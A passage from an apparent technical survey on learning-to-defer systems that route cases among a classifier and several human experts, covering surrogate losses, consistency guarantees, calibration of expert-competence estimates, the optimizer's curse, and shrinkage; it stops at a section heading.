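Verma and colleagues extended this approach to J experts in two ways. Their additive softmax loss puts all K + J scores into one softmax and adds a term for each expert:

−log q_y − Σ_j 1{m_j = y} · log q_{K+j}

For each correct expert, the loss includes a term that rewards the router for giving that expert a larger share of the total. An expert who is wrong adds no term, but their share shrinks as the correct options' shares grow.

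The one-vs-all loss gives each score its own yes-or-no question instead: "is this the true label?" for a label, and "is this expert right?" for an expert. Let σ(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), which turns a score into a number between 0 and 1. In its logistic version, the loss is

−log σ(s_y) − Σ_{k≠y} log(1 − σ(s_k)) − Σ_j [ 1{m_j = y} · log σ(s_{K+j}) + 1{m_j ≠ y} · log(1 − σ(s_{K+j})) ]

Each term in the loss contains only one score. The first term raises the true label's score, and the next sum lowers the scores of all other labels. The last sum raises the score of each expert who was right and lowers the score of each expert who was wrong.

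Both losses use the same prediction rule. The classifier's answer h(x) is the label with the highest score. If that score is higher than every expert's, the system uses h(x). Otherwise, it sends the case to the highest-scoring expert.

The consistency proof for the additive softmax loss uses the same argument as the proof for one expert. At a fixed x, the weights are η_1(x) to η_K(x) and α_1(x) to α_J(x), which add up to 1 + Σ_j α_j(x). The best shares are these weights divided by their total, so they have the same order as the true probabilities. The argument doesn't need Verma and colleagues' assumption that the experts answer independently, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages however much the experts' mistakes overlap.

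For the one-vs-all loss, the average loss at a fixed x splits into K + J separate yes-or-no problems. Each has the form −p · log σ(s) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(s)), where p is the probability that the answer is yes. The minimum is at σ(s) = p, and σ increases with s, so the most probable option again gets the highest score. The proof also works for other binary losses whose average is lowest only at the true probability. The two losses lead to the same decisions in the limit, but probabilities are easier to recover from the one-vs-all scores.

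### One training step, worked through

The losses change the scores differently during training. In an example with two labels and two experts, all four scores start at zero. Under the additive softmax loss, each option i then has a share q_i of 0.25. If V options are correct, the gradient for option i is V · q_i − 1 if that option is correct and V · q_i if it is wrong. This is a special case of a formula that Montreuil and colleagues give in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates*. Under the one-vs-all loss, the gradient is σ(s_i) − 1 for a correct option and σ(s_i) for a wrong one, where s_i is the option's score and σ(0) = 0.5. Gradient descent moves each score in the opposite direction to its gradient. The table shows the resulting changes for a learning rate of 1, assuming the scores can move independently.

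| Change in score | Softmax, no expert right | Softmax, one right | Softmax, both right | One-vs-all, all three situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | +0.75 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Wrong label | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 | −0.50 |
| Expert who is right | – | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Expert who is wrong | −0.25 | −0.50 | – | −0.50 |

When only one expert reads the image correctly, the softmax and one-vs-all losses produce identical steps. When both experts read it correctly, the softmax step toward the true label shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25 and the step away from the wrong label grows from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the image and its label are the same. The one-vs-all steps on the labels stay at 0.5.

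The gap between the true and the wrong label widens by 1 in every column, so the classifier learns equally well from this first step in all of them. The problem appears later in training, for example when the true label's share has reached 0.4. If neither expert is right on the next case of this kind, the softmax loss raises the true label's score by 0.6. If both are right, the gradient is 3 × 0.4 − 1 = 0.2, so the step lowers that score by 0.2. This happens because the shares of the three correct options can total at most one, and the loss lowers the score of any correct option whose share exceeds a third. The one-vs-all loss never lowers the score of a correct option.

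### The earlier mixture-of-experts objective

Before these losses, Hemmer and colleagues had trained their allocation system with a mixture of experts, a standard design in which one network decides how much weight each of several predictors gets. Here the weights w_0(x) to w_J(x) sum to one, with w_0 for the classifier and w_j for expert j. If p_y(x) is the classifier's probability for the true label, the team's probability for that label is

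w_0(x) · p_y(x) + Σ_j w_j(x) · 1{m_j = y}

and training minimises its negative logarithm. In use, the party with the largest weight gets the case.

This objective is inconsistent. Suppose two labels have probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and a single expert is right 75% of the time whichever label is true. The optimal rule defers, because 0.75 is more than 0.7. But the objective is lowest when the classifier has a weight of 0.5625 and the expert 0.4375, so the case goes to the classifier. More data or a larger network would not help, since this is the exact minimum.

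The reason is that training evaluates a blend of the classifier and the expert, while the finished system uses only one of them. When the expert is wrong, only the classifier's part of the blend keeps the probability of the correct answer above zero, and the penalty grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Training therefore gives the classifier weight to limit the penalty for the expert's mistakes, even when the classifier is less likely to be right. Verma and colleagues also concluded that the objective is inconsistent, but their proof changes the distribution of cases as the tolerance shrinks, whereas the definition of consistency requires a fixed distribution. The example above shows the inconsistency with a fixed distribution.

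Mozannar and Sontag found a different problem with a related objective, which weights the classifier's loss and the expert's error separately. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, the system learned never to defer. The classifier memorised its training images, so its training loss went to zero while the expert's error did not change, and the classifier always looked like the better choice.

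### The first accuracy tests

Verma and colleagues compared both of their losses with the mixture of experts, a classifier alone and the best single expert. They used three datasets: HAM10000 (skin lesions), 10,000 galaxy images from Galaxy Zoo, and HateSpeech (posts labelled for hate speech and offensive language). They split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and repeated every run with three random seeds.

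The researchers simulated ten experts per dataset and enlarged the team from two to ten, generally adding better experts later. For skin lesions, the first expert guessed at random. Later ones included a melanoma specialist who recognised 75% of melanomas but only 15% of other lesions, and two experienced dermatologists at the end. One of the ten was a neural network with access to details such as the patient's age. For the other two datasets, the researchers sampled answers from recorded human annotations and degraded some of them, for instance by flipping 30% of one expert's answers.

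On HateSpeech, all three training methods did about equally well. On HAM10000 and Galaxy Zoo, the additive softmax system and the mixture of experts were sometimes less accurate than the classifier alone, but the one-vs-all system never was. The optimal rule is never less accurate than the classifier, so training with a consistent loss had not reached the optimal rule with this amount of data.

In another test, on CIFAR-10, the researchers copied one simulated expert between 4 and 20 times. The expert was right 70% of the time on five of the ten categories and guessed on the rest. The one-vs-all loss was more accurate with up to 12 copies, but the additive softmax loss was more accurate with 20. These tests date from 2023 and used only simulated experts, so they are weak evidence about which loss a hospital should choose today.

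### Guarantees for restricted models

The consistency guarantee assumes a network that can represent any function. A real model can represent only a limited set of functions, called *H*, such as all linear functions or all networks of a certain size.

Anqi Mao, Mehryar Mohri and Yutao Zhong developed most of the theory for this situation. They began by generalising the additive softmax loss. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, presents the resulting family and its guarantees. Its members have the form

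ℓ(s, y) + Σ_j (1 − c_j) · ℓ(s, K+j)

where ℓ(s, i) is a standard classification loss that is low when option i has a high score, and c_j is the cost of sending the case to expert j, between 0 and 1. If c_j is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and ℓ(s, i) = −log q_i, this is the additive softmax loss. Replacing the logarithm with 1 − q_i gives the mean absolute error, which limits the penalty for any single case to 1 per term. Fractional costs can represent a partly useful answer or, after rescaling, a consultation price.

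For this family, they proved H-consistency bounds. These bounds limit how far a model's system error can exceed the best in H, given how far its surrogate loss exceeds the best in H. They hold for every model in H at any stage of training, including a network that has only partly converged. For the additive softmax loss and an unrestricted model, Montreuil and colleagues give the bound as √(2(J + 1) · ε), where ε is the excess surrogate loss. With three experts (J = 3) and ε = 0.01, the system's error rate is at most 28 percentage points above the optimum. To guarantee a gap of at most one percentage point, ε would have to be about 0.00001. The bound proves that training works in principle, but it is far too loose to predict how accurate a clinic's system will be.

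For a restricted model, the bound also contains a correction called the minimizability gap. This is the difference between the lowest average loss achievable with a single function in H and the lowest achievable with a different function from H for each x. The gap is zero for unrestricted models. For a linear model on a complicated task it can be large, and in that case a system that minimises the surrogate perfectly may still perform much worse than the best linear policy.

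A loss is realizable H-consistent if minimising it over H gives a system without errors whenever some model in H, together with the experts, makes no errors. This guarantee is exact and holds for simple models, but it applies only to tasks on which an error-free system is possible. Realizable H-consistency and H-consistency bounds do not imply each other, since the minimizability gap in those bounds may not vanish even when a perfect policy exists.

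Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) note that neither of the two losses by Verma and colleagues is realizable H-consistent. The additive softmax loss fails because its term −log q_y applies to every case, including those that an expert always gets right. A flexible network can still learn all the labels, but a linear model may have to lose accuracy on cases it should keep to fit the labels of cases it should hand over.

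### The 2025 losses and the excluded logarithm

Mao and colleagues designed a loss that stops asking for the label when an expert will do. They first rewrote the system's error in an equivalent form and then replaced its jumps with a smooth decreasing function Ψ. If N experts are right on a case, the loss is

(1 − N) · Ψ(q_y) + Σ_{j right} Ψ(q_y + q_{K+j})

When no expert is right, only Ψ(q_y) remains, so the network must learn to predict the label. When one expert j is right, the first term disappears and the loss is Ψ(q_y + q_{K+j}). This loss depends only on the combined share of the label and that expert, so the model can defer to the expert without penalty.

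When two experts are right, the first term becomes −Ψ(q_y). This is harmless if Ψ has a finite limit at zero. With the logarithmic choice Ψ(u) = −log u, however, the term is log q_y, which falls towards minus infinity as the true label's share goes to zero. If that share is 0.001 and the two experts divide the rest equally, the loss on the case is about −5.5. At a share of 0.000001, it is about −12.4. Training could lower the average loss without limit by suppressing correct labels on such cases, whatever happened on the others. The realizability theorem for two or more experts therefore requires Ψ to have a finite limit at zero, which rules out the logarithm. The logarithm is allowed with a single expert because this problem doesn't arise.

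The simplest member that qualifies is Ψ(u) = 1 − u, which makes the loss one minus the total share of all correct options. A perfect policy can bring this loss to zero by scaling up its scores. When the system picks a wrong option, that option has the highest of the K + J shares, so the loss is at least 1/(K + J). The average loss can therefore be zero only if the system makes no errors. Mao and colleagues also prove an H-consistency bound for this member, under which the system error is at most K + J times the excess loss when the minimizability gaps are zero.

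The theorem also covers the functions (1 − u^q)/q for q between 0 and 1. The loss is then bounded below, but it can still be negative when two experts are right, and the published proof does not address this. The case for the linear member, 1 − u, is stronger.

In a simulation where a linear policy could be perfect, the new losses with q = 0.7 and q = 1 came close to 100% system accuracy, while the earlier losses did not. The gains were small on four photo datasets where perfect accuracy was not achievable. The photo experiments used two simulated experts, who each knew a different 30% of the categories.

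| Dataset | Accuracy, earlier losses | Accuracy, linear member | Kept by classifier, earlier losses | Kept by classifier, linear member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.9–92.0% | 92.2% | 63–67% | 39% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.1–64.9% | 65.4% | 40–49% | 34% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 95.8–95.9% | 96.1% | 65–79% | 27% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 50.6–50.9% | 51.1% | 46–47% | 22% |

Mao and colleagues describe the accuracies as comparable and do not claim an advantage on such data. The losses differ much more in how often they defer. On the house numbers, the new loss sent 73% of cases to experts, at least twice as many as the earlier losses, and improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points. A loss that accepts any correct option does not favor the classifier unless it penalizes consultations.

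### Joint training or a fixed classifier

All the losses so far train the classifier and the router together. Two-stage training first fits an ordinary classifier, usually with cross-entropy, and then freezes it. A router then learns which of J + 1 parties should answer, with the frozen classifier as one of them. For a classifier and one expert, Mao and colleagues give the loss

c_0 · log(1 + exp(r_0 − r_1)) + c_1 · log(1 + exp(r_1 − r_0))

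Here r_0 and r_1 are the router's scores for the classifier and the expert, and c_0 and c_1 are 1 if the classifier or the expert, respectively, was wrong and 0 if it was right. If only the classifier was wrong, the loss falls as the expert's score rises above the classifier's. If both were right, the loss is zero, so the case does not affect training. If both were wrong, the loss is lowest when the scores are equal.

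A consistent two-stage loss leads to the best router for a given classifier, but not necessarily to the best combination of classifier and router. If the classifier is poor, the router can send cases to experts instead, but it cannot improve the classifier. With three or more parties, Mao and colleagues prove both guarantees for their new two-stage loss by assuming that at most one party is right on any case. Their three simulated experts met this assumption because each knew a separate part of the categories, but real teams rarely meet it, since most people get the easy cases right. The earlier two-stage loss that Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023 is consistent, but it is realizable H-consistent only for constant costs, which excludes costs that depend on whether the expert was wrong.

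Joint training has the clearest advantage when data is scarce. Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who knew five of the ten CIFAR-10 categories perfectly and guessed on the others. With 2,000 training images, their joint system was right 70.1% of the time, against 62.3% for a system that trained one network to classify and another to predict whether the expert would be right. With the full training set, joint training led by only about one percentage point, averaged over experts of different skill. Some of the separate system's disadvantage probably came from having to train both networks from scratch without sharing what they learned about images.

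Montreuil and colleagues measured the effect of sharing one network between the classifier and the router. They tested this on photographs of clothing, with a panel of eight simulated specialists and larger panels made by duplicating them. Their loss uses a softmax for the labels alone and a separate yes-or-no task for each expert. When the classifier and the router are separate networks, the loss splits into two independent parts, so training them together or one after the other leads to the same solutions. In the test, both schedules reached about 95.5% system accuracy, differing by less than 0.1 percentage points. A single shared network reached 95.9%. An earlier two-stage method by Mao, Mohri and Zhong reached 90.4% to 91.2% under the same conditions, so in this test the choice of method mattered about ten times as much as sharing a network.

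Alves and colleagues warn that joint training can produce a classifier that fails when the experts are unavailable, and the linear loss from 2025 is an extreme example. Training with this loss raises the true label's score in proportion to that label's current share of the weight, so the classifier learns almost nothing once the experts hold nearly all of it. Montreuil and colleagues tested the loss on CIFAR-10H, a set of photographs with recorded human labels, using 5, 10 or 20 human answers per photograph. The system was right about 95% of the time, but its classifier alone was right on only 6% to 8% of the photographs, worse than guessing among the ten categories. A classifier trained by itself on the same features reached 89%, as did the classifiers trained with the other joint losses in that test, including both of Verma and colleagues' losses. Those losses are still not safe in general,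 since *When More Experts Hurt* (2026) reports that jointly trained classifiers can lose accuracy in multi-expert systems even when consulting an expert carries no penalty.

This weakness does not show up in system accuracy while the experts are available, so an organisation that trains jointly should also test the classifier on all cases, including those it normally defers. Two-stage training avoids the problem but gives up the few tenths of a point that a shared network added in the clothing test.

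### Predicting numbers

Some tasks call for a number instead of a label, such as a child's bone age from an X-ray of the hand. A network cannot score each of infinitely many possible answers, so the softmax over K + J options has no direct equivalent. The optimal rule still compares expected losses. With squared error, the model's best prediction is the average of y given x, and its expected loss is the variance of y given x. If that variance is 64 (a typical error of 8 months) and an expert's mean squared error on similar images is 49, the system should defer unless consulting the expert adds more than 15 to the loss. Mao develops surrogate losses for this problem that work with several experts and any bounded regression loss, and proves H-consistency bounds for them. The penalty for deferring may depend on both the case and the true value, and the method has joint and two-stage versions.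 Earlier work on regression with a reject option is the special case of a single expert, squared error and a penalty that does not depend on the true value.

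## Estimating each expert's chance of being right

The router only needs its K + J scores in the right order to send each case to whoever is most likely to get it right. Other uses need actual probabilities. For example, a clinic can subtract a consultation price of 0.05 from a competence of 0.90, but not from a score of 1.3. Probabilities also make the router easier to check. If it gives a radiologist a 0.9 chance of being right on some kind of film, the clinic can count how often that radiologist is right on such films.

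The estimates must all be on the same scale. If the router overestimates only the generalist's accuracy by five points, it will send the generalist some films that a specialist would read better. If it overestimates every expert's accuracy by five points, it still chooses the right expert but defers cases that the classifier should have kept.

### Calibration of an expert estimate

Let α̂_j(x) be the router's estimate of expert j's competence. Verma and colleagues call this estimate calibrated if, for every value c,

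P(m_j = y | α̂_j(x) = c) = c

To test calibration, one groups held-out cases with similar estimates and compares the estimates with the expert's accuracy in each group. Suppose the router gives an expert a 0.90 chance of being right on each of 100 cases, of which the expert gets 84 right, and a 0.70 chance on each of another 300, of which the expert gets 213 right. The gaps between estimate and accuracy are 0.06 and 0.01. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps weighted by the number of cases, which is 0.0225, or about 2%.

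### Recovering competence from the scores

Under the additive softmax loss, an expert's share of the softmax is not the expert's competence. If t_j is expert j's share, the consistency proof gives the best possible shares as

t_j = α_j / (1 + Σ_i α_i)

Adding these up over all experts shows that the labels together keep 1 − Σ_i t_i = 1 / (1 + Σ_i α_i). Dividing the first equation by the second gives

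α_j = t_j / (1 − Σ_i t_i)

An expert's estimated competence is therefore their share divided by the labels' combined share. If two experts have shares of 0.30 each, the labels have 0.40, and each expert's estimated competence is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. If the experts have 0.35 each, the labels have 0.30, and the estimate is 1.17, which is not a probability. This can happen because the softmax only requires the shares to sum to one. The estimates are valid only if no expert's share exceeds the labels' combined share.

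The formula becomes more sensitive to errors in the network's output as the number of experts grows. With two experts who are each right 80% of the time, the labels should have a combined share of 0.385. If the network gives the labels 0.02 too little and divides that amount equally between the experts, each expert's estimated chance of being right rises from 0.80 to 0.87. With ten such experts, the labels should have a combined share of only 0.111, and the same error raises every estimate to almost 1.

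Verma and colleagues also warn that an error about one expert is likely to spread to the others. Suppose both experts' shares should be 0.30, leaving 0.40 for the labels, but the network gives expert 1 a share of 0.35 and the labels 0.35. The estimate for expert 2 then rises from 0.75 to 0.86, even though expert 2's share is correct.

The experts' estimates are linked because they share a denominator. In terms of scores, expert j's estimate is exp(s_{K+j}) / Σ_k exp(s_k), where the sum runs over the labels. Raising only expert 1's score would leave expert 2's estimate unchanged, because expert 2 and the labels would lose softmax probability in the same proportion. But training also moves the label scores, by amounts that depend on how many experts were right. Errors in the label scores therefore affect every expert's estimate.

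The one-vs-all loss avoids both faults. Its estimate for expert j is σ(s_{K+j}), which is always between 0 and 1 and uses only that expert's score. Errors can still spread between experts, but only through shared network layers. Two other losses also recover the true competences in the limit: the asymmetric softmax, a variant of the softmax loss, and the decoupled loss of Montreuil and colleagues, which uses a softmax for the labels alone and a separate yes-or-no task for each expert. Alves and colleagues train a single model of correctness for the whole team, with the expert's number as an input, which can help when there are few records per expert.

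### Calibration and accuracy in simulations

Verma and colleagues also measured calibration in their CIFAR-10 test with 4 to 20 copies of one simulated expert. The average calibration error was about 2% with the one-vs-all loss and about 4.5% with the additive softmax loss. The researchers capped softmax estimates above 1 at 1, which can only bring them closer to the true frequency, so the softmax error would have been at least as large without the cap.

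In a second simulation, one of four experts always guessed, while the other three improved from 20% to 95% accuracy on five categories. With the one-vs-all loss, the estimate for the guesser stayed accurate. With the additive softmax loss, its calibration error rose almost in step with the other experts' accuracy, except for a dip when that accuracy reached 80%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the system made the guesser look better than random. Someone who guesses among ten categories is right 10% of the time, so an error of more than ten points must be an overestimate, even though calibration error alone doesn't show whether an estimate is too high or too low. This fault could matter in a hospital with one weak reader among several strong ones.

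The one-vs-all loss also gave better-calibrated estimates in the researchers' tests on skin lesions, galaxies and hate speech, though few of the experts in those tests gave unaltered human answers.

Yet with 20 copies of the CIFAR-10 expert, the additive softmax system was more accurate, even though its calibration was still worse. The copies were equally competent, so it did not matter which of them received a case. A calibration error could reduce accuracy only by moving an expert's estimate past the classifier's confidence and so changing whether the system deferred. When the two are close, the wrong choice reduces accuracy only slightly. System accuracy also depends on the classifier, which the experts' calibration error does not measure.

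A later test by Montreuil and colleagues suggests that the classifier can be the weak point of the one-vs-all loss. They trained on CIFAR-10 with 8, 16 or 32 largely redundant simulated experts. Between 8 and 32 experts, the accuracy of the one-vs-all classifier fell from 87.5% to 84.4%, and the accuracy of the whole system fell from 90.1% to 88.0%. A classifier trained alone reached about 91%. The additive softmax system did much worse, falling from 81.5% to 71.2%, so its advantage with 20 identical experts does not extend to all large teams.

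### What average calibration leaves out

An estimate can be calibrated and still be of little use. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) notes that two very different predictors can both be calibrated while only one is informative. In the clinic with three radiologists, a router that used each radiologist's overall accuracy as its estimate for every film would have zero calibration error. But it would send the infants' films to the chest specialist instead of the paediatric radiologist, which would lower system accuracy from 94.7% to 92.3%.

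The estimates therefore need to be calibrated within each specialty as well as overall. Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, work out how finely cases must be grouped when a router chooses between one person and a fixed classifier. They assume that the router's estimate equals the person's average accuracy within each group, and that the classifier's confidence is constant within each group. They prove that the router then makes as few errors as possible if and only if no group mixes cases the person should take with cases the classifier should keep. With several experts, a group also must not mix cases that should go to different experts.

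The condition is easier to meet if the router receives the classifier's probabilities as input, as in the early system of Madras and colleagues. Otherwise, the router has to learn from x alone where the classifier is confident.

A router cannot learn differences in an expert's accuracy that depend on information it lacks. Suppose a radiologist is right 95% of the time when a patient's earlier films are available and 65% of the time when they are not, and half the patients have earlier films. The classifier is right 85% of the time in both groups. A router given only the new film correctly estimates the radiologist's chance of being right at 80% and leaves every case to the classifier. Adding a field that records whether earlier films are available would let the router defer the cases with earlier films to the radiologist and raise accuracy from 85% to 90%, which more training on the same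 inputs could not do.

Calibration is also a poor measure of whether the router ranks the experts correctly. Halving every expert's estimate would ruin calibration without changing the order. *The Routing Plateau* (2026), a study of routers that choose among language models, measures ranking separately with a statistic called concordance. For each question, it takes every pair of models in which one was right and the other wrong, and counts how often the router gave the right one the higher score. The same statistic would work for radiologists. Including the classifier in the pairs would also test the decision to defer.

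A low calibration error does provide some protection, because expected calibration error is an upper limit on the loss from trusting a set of probabilities (*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, 2025). The limit is loose, so a large error may do little harm, and it does not cover the loss from using uninformative probabilities in the first place, as in the clinic. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026), which learns experts' accuracies from delayed feedback, instead evaluates its estimates by deferral regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best deferral policy. Regret is closer to what a clinic cares about, but measuring it requires knowing or estimating how well the best policy would do.

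### The highest of many noisy estimates

Suppose ten experts are each right 80% of the time on some kind of case. The router's estimates of their accuracy have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05, about the noise from judging each expert on 64 past answers. The router acts on the highest of the ten estimates. The expected maximum of ten such errors is 1.54 standard deviations, or 0.077, so the highest estimate is 0.877 on average rather than 0.8.

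Suppose the classifier is right on 85% of these cases and the router is given this figure. The router should then leave every case to the classifier, but it will defer whenever at least one of the ten estimates is above 0.85, which happens 82% of the time. Each deferral lowers the chance of being right from 85% to 80%. The table repeats the calculation for other team sizes.

| Number of experts | Average top estimate | Wrongly deferred | System accuracy on these cases |
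|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 16% | 0.842 |
| 2 | 0.828 | 29% | 0.835 |
| 5 | 0.858 | 58% | 0.821 |
| 10 | 0.877 | 82% | 0.809 |
| 20 | 0.893 | 97% | 0.802 |

The average calibration error understates this problem. The estimates for the ten experts are off by 4 points on average, some too high and some too low, but the estimate that the router acts on is too high by almost 8 points.

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect for decisions in general and showed that the option with the highest estimated value will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the size of the overstatement as the noise multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of candidates. Auctions have the same problem, because the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In experiments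 cited there, groups of six or seven bidders lost money, while groups of three or four made some profit.

The overstatement shrinks when the options differ, because the highest estimate then more often belongs to the best option. Smith and Winkler calculated this for three options, and their 2007 correction replaced the original figures, most of which were too low. If the three are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations. The excess falls to 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.21 if they are two apart. With noise of 0.05, the top estimate would be about 4 points too high for three equally good experts, but only about 1 point too high for three whose competences were 10 points apart. Routers are therefore most likely to defer too much when the experts are similar.

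*StartLux-Decision* (2026) measured a drop of this kind in a language model's answers rather than people's. Of the individual answers the model rated at 80–90% confidence, 92% were correct. When the system generated 32 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest rating, only 78% of the kept answers rated at 80–90% were correct.

Calibration can also fail without noise. Suppose the router rates a dermatologist at 0.85 on a large group of lesions, and the dermatologist is right on 85% of them. If the router sends only the lesions the classifier is unsure about, and these are harder for people too, the dermatologist may be right on only 78% of the lesions received. *Lost in the Funnel* (Somani, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general condition. Calibration survives if the selection depends only on the score and on chance, but fails if the selection uses other information that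 helps predict the outcome, which here is the classifier's confidence.

This failure occurred in a Microsoft advertising system that estimates whether an advertisement is relevant to a search. The estimates had a calibration error of 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points when the model produced them, and about 8 points after later filters removed some of the advertisements. The model had not changed. Almost all the additional error came from the filters, because the advertisements that remained were less relevant than their scores implied.

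### Recalibration

The simplest repair is to adjust each expert's estimates on new cases. Verma and colleagues suggest dividing each expert's score by a temperature, T_j, before applying the sigmoid. A temperature of 2 turns an estimate of 0.95 into 0.81 and one of 0.60 into 0.55. This corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it leaves an estimate of 0.5 unchanged even if the expert is right only 40% of the time on those cases. Adding a constant to the score corrects such errors too. Isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve, is even more flexible but needs more data.

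None of these adjustments can separate cases that had the same estimate before. If the router's estimate for the chest specialist is 0.917 on both adults and infants, recalibrating on all films will still give both groups the same estimate. The clinic would have to recalibrate separately for infants, using enough of their films to measure the specialist's accuracy on them.

The choice of cases for recalibration matters too. Somani and colleagues fitted an isotonic curve to the advertisements that had passed the filters, instead of all the advertisements the model had scored. In a live test, this reduced the calibration error at the point of decision by 60% in one region and 71% in the other. A clinic could likewise recalibrate the estimates for each radiologist on the films the router sends to that radiologist. In the ten-expert example, this would show that experts with a top estimate of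 about 0.88 are right only 80% of the time, and the router would stop deferring those cases.

However, better estimates change which cases each expert receives, so Somani and colleagues recommend refitting the curve periodically. They also had about 500,000 labelled advertisements, far more than the number of cases a clinic could collect for each radiologist. With only 64 answers per expert, the recalibrated estimates would be as noisy as those in the example.

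### Shrinkage and Bayesian estimates

Shrinkage reduces the effect of noise by moving each estimate towards the group's average. If μ is the average competence, τ is the standard deviation of the experts' true competences and s_j is the standard deviation of the error in expert j's estimate, the adjusted estimate is

μ + b_j · (α̂_j − μ), with b_j = τ² / (τ² + s_j²)

*SAGE* (2026) considers a similar problem, choosing the best of several prompts for a language model. It explains that a precise estimate barely changes, while a noisy one moves almost all the way to the average.

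τ has to be estimated from the data, for example by taking the variance of the experts' estimates and subtracting the part that noise would explain. In the ten-expert example, noise explains all of the variance apart from chance variation, so τ is close to zero. All the estimates then move to about 0.80, and the classifier keeps its cases. If the experts' true competences had a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the noise, b_j would be one half and an estimate of 0.88 would become 0.84. The classifier would still keep the case, because its own estimate is 0.85.

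Shrinkage preserves the order of the experts when all the estimates are equally noisy, and changes only how they compare with the classifier. It can also change the order if some experts have longer records than others. For example, the clinic might base its Bayesian estimates on a prior, a belief about competence before seeing the expert's own record, worth 20 answers of which 16 were right. A new radiologist who gets 19 of 20 films right has a raw accuracy of 0.95 and a Bayesian estimate of (16 + 19) / (20 + 20) = 0.875. A colleague with 180 of 200 right has a lower raw accuracy, 0.90, but a higher estimate, 0.891, so the clinic sends the case to the colleague.

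Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian estimates to correct the optimizer's curse. If the prior is right, each estimate equals the expert's expected competence given all the data. The router chooses using only those data, so its choice adds no information about the expert. This is also why such estimates satisfy the condition of Somani and colleagues. In practice, the prior usually has to be estimated from the team itself, an approach called hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's retrospective on this work, notes that Smith and Winkler and a similar paper published a year later both used this approach.

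Shrinkage does the most harm to an exceptional expert with a short record, because it moves an accurate raw estimate far towards the average. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem in product experiments at Meta, where the changes chosen for launch tend to look better than they are. Its method adapts the amount of shrinkage to each experiment, and it reduced bias more than existing methods did in simulations and real evaluations. A hospital could also shrink each radiologist's estimate towards the average for their specialty, so that generalists' results on infants would not pull down a new paediatric radiologist's estimate.

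How much correction is best depends on its purpose. *Valuing Winners* (2026) shows that the best method for correcting an overstated estimate differs from the best method for reducing regret, the loss from choosing the wrong option. A hospital that wants to forecast the accuracy of its system needs an unbiased estimate for whichever expert the router chooses. An error in that estimate matters for routing only if it changes who gets the case.

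## Learning competence from incomplete records and changing teams

Every estimate of an expert's competence depends on that expert's past answers, and most organisations have far fewer of these than the standard losses require. The additive softmax and one-vs-all losses sum over all J experts on every training case, so they need an answer from each expert on each case. A fraud department with nine analysts would need 90,000 reviews to train on 10,000 alerts, but its normal work produces about 10,000. Alves and colleagues note that the department would have to collect the rest purely for training, which may be too expensive or impossible.

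Training only on cases that every expert has labeled wastes most of the data. If each of three radiologists has read a random 30% of a clinic's films, all three have read only about 2.7% of them.

Using incomplete cases in the additive softmax loss causes a different problem. An expert adds a term to the loss only by answering correctly, so a missing answer has the same effect as a mistake. If expert j has answered a random share π_j of the cases, their weight in the loss falls from α_j to π_j · α_j. A radiologist who is right 90% of the time but has read only 30% of the films gets a weight of 0.27, so the case would go to a colleague who is right 60% of the time but has read half of the films, for a weight of 0.30.

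Dividing each expert's term by π_j restores the right weight on average. In their work on buying advice for experts, Montreuil and colleagues show that this kind of weighting adds noise but is unbiased if the probabilities are known and positive and if, given the input, the gaps do not depend on the outcomes. The same arithmetic applies to missing answers. Suppose an expert is right 80% of the time and has answered 100 of 1,000 cases. The expert's plain accuracy on the answered cases has a standard error of 4 points, while the weighted estimate has a standard error of 8.6 points because it also varies with the number of cases the expert happened to answer.

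The one-vs-all loss is easier to adapt to incomplete records. It has a separate yes-or-no task for each expert, so training can skip the terms for experts who did not answer.

### One model for the whole team

The human expertise model of Alves and colleagues needs only one answer per case. A record holds the case x_i, its true label y_i, the number j_i of the expert who reviewed it, and that expert's answer m_i. The model takes the case and the expert's number as inputs and produces a score s(x, j). The sigmoid σ turns this score into an estimate of α_j(x). With N records, training minimises

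−(1/N) Σ_i [ 1{m_i = y_i} · log σ(s(x_i, j_i)) + 1{m_i ≠ y_i} · log(1 − σ(s(x_i, j_i))) ]

This is ordinary binary classification, predicting whether a given expert was right on a given case. A case with three answers becomes three records. For each expert and kind of case, the loss is lowest when σ(s) equals the expert's accuracy on the recorded cases of that kind. If the experts also see something that is not in x, such as the classifier's score, the model can take that as another input.

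Sharing one model across experts helps most with rare cases. Suppose nine analysts have reviewed 1,000 applications each, and 2% of applications involve an unusual document. Each analyst has seen about 20 of these, so an estimated accuracy of 80% on them has a standard error of 9 percentage points. The team has seen 180, so its average accuracy has a standard error of 3 points. A shared model can use all 180 to learn how hard such applications are, and use each analyst's own 20 to adjust the estimate for that analyst.

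The model must also be able to learn that experts have different strengths. If the score were the sum of one term for the case and one for the expert, s(x, j) = a(x) + b_j, the expert with the largest b_j would score best on every case, even those better suited to a specialist. Decision trees and neural networks can avoid this by learning how each expert's score depends on the case. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) expect a shared model of people's past decisions to do better when people decide in similar ways, and separate models to do better when their habits differ widely.

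### Filling in the missing answers

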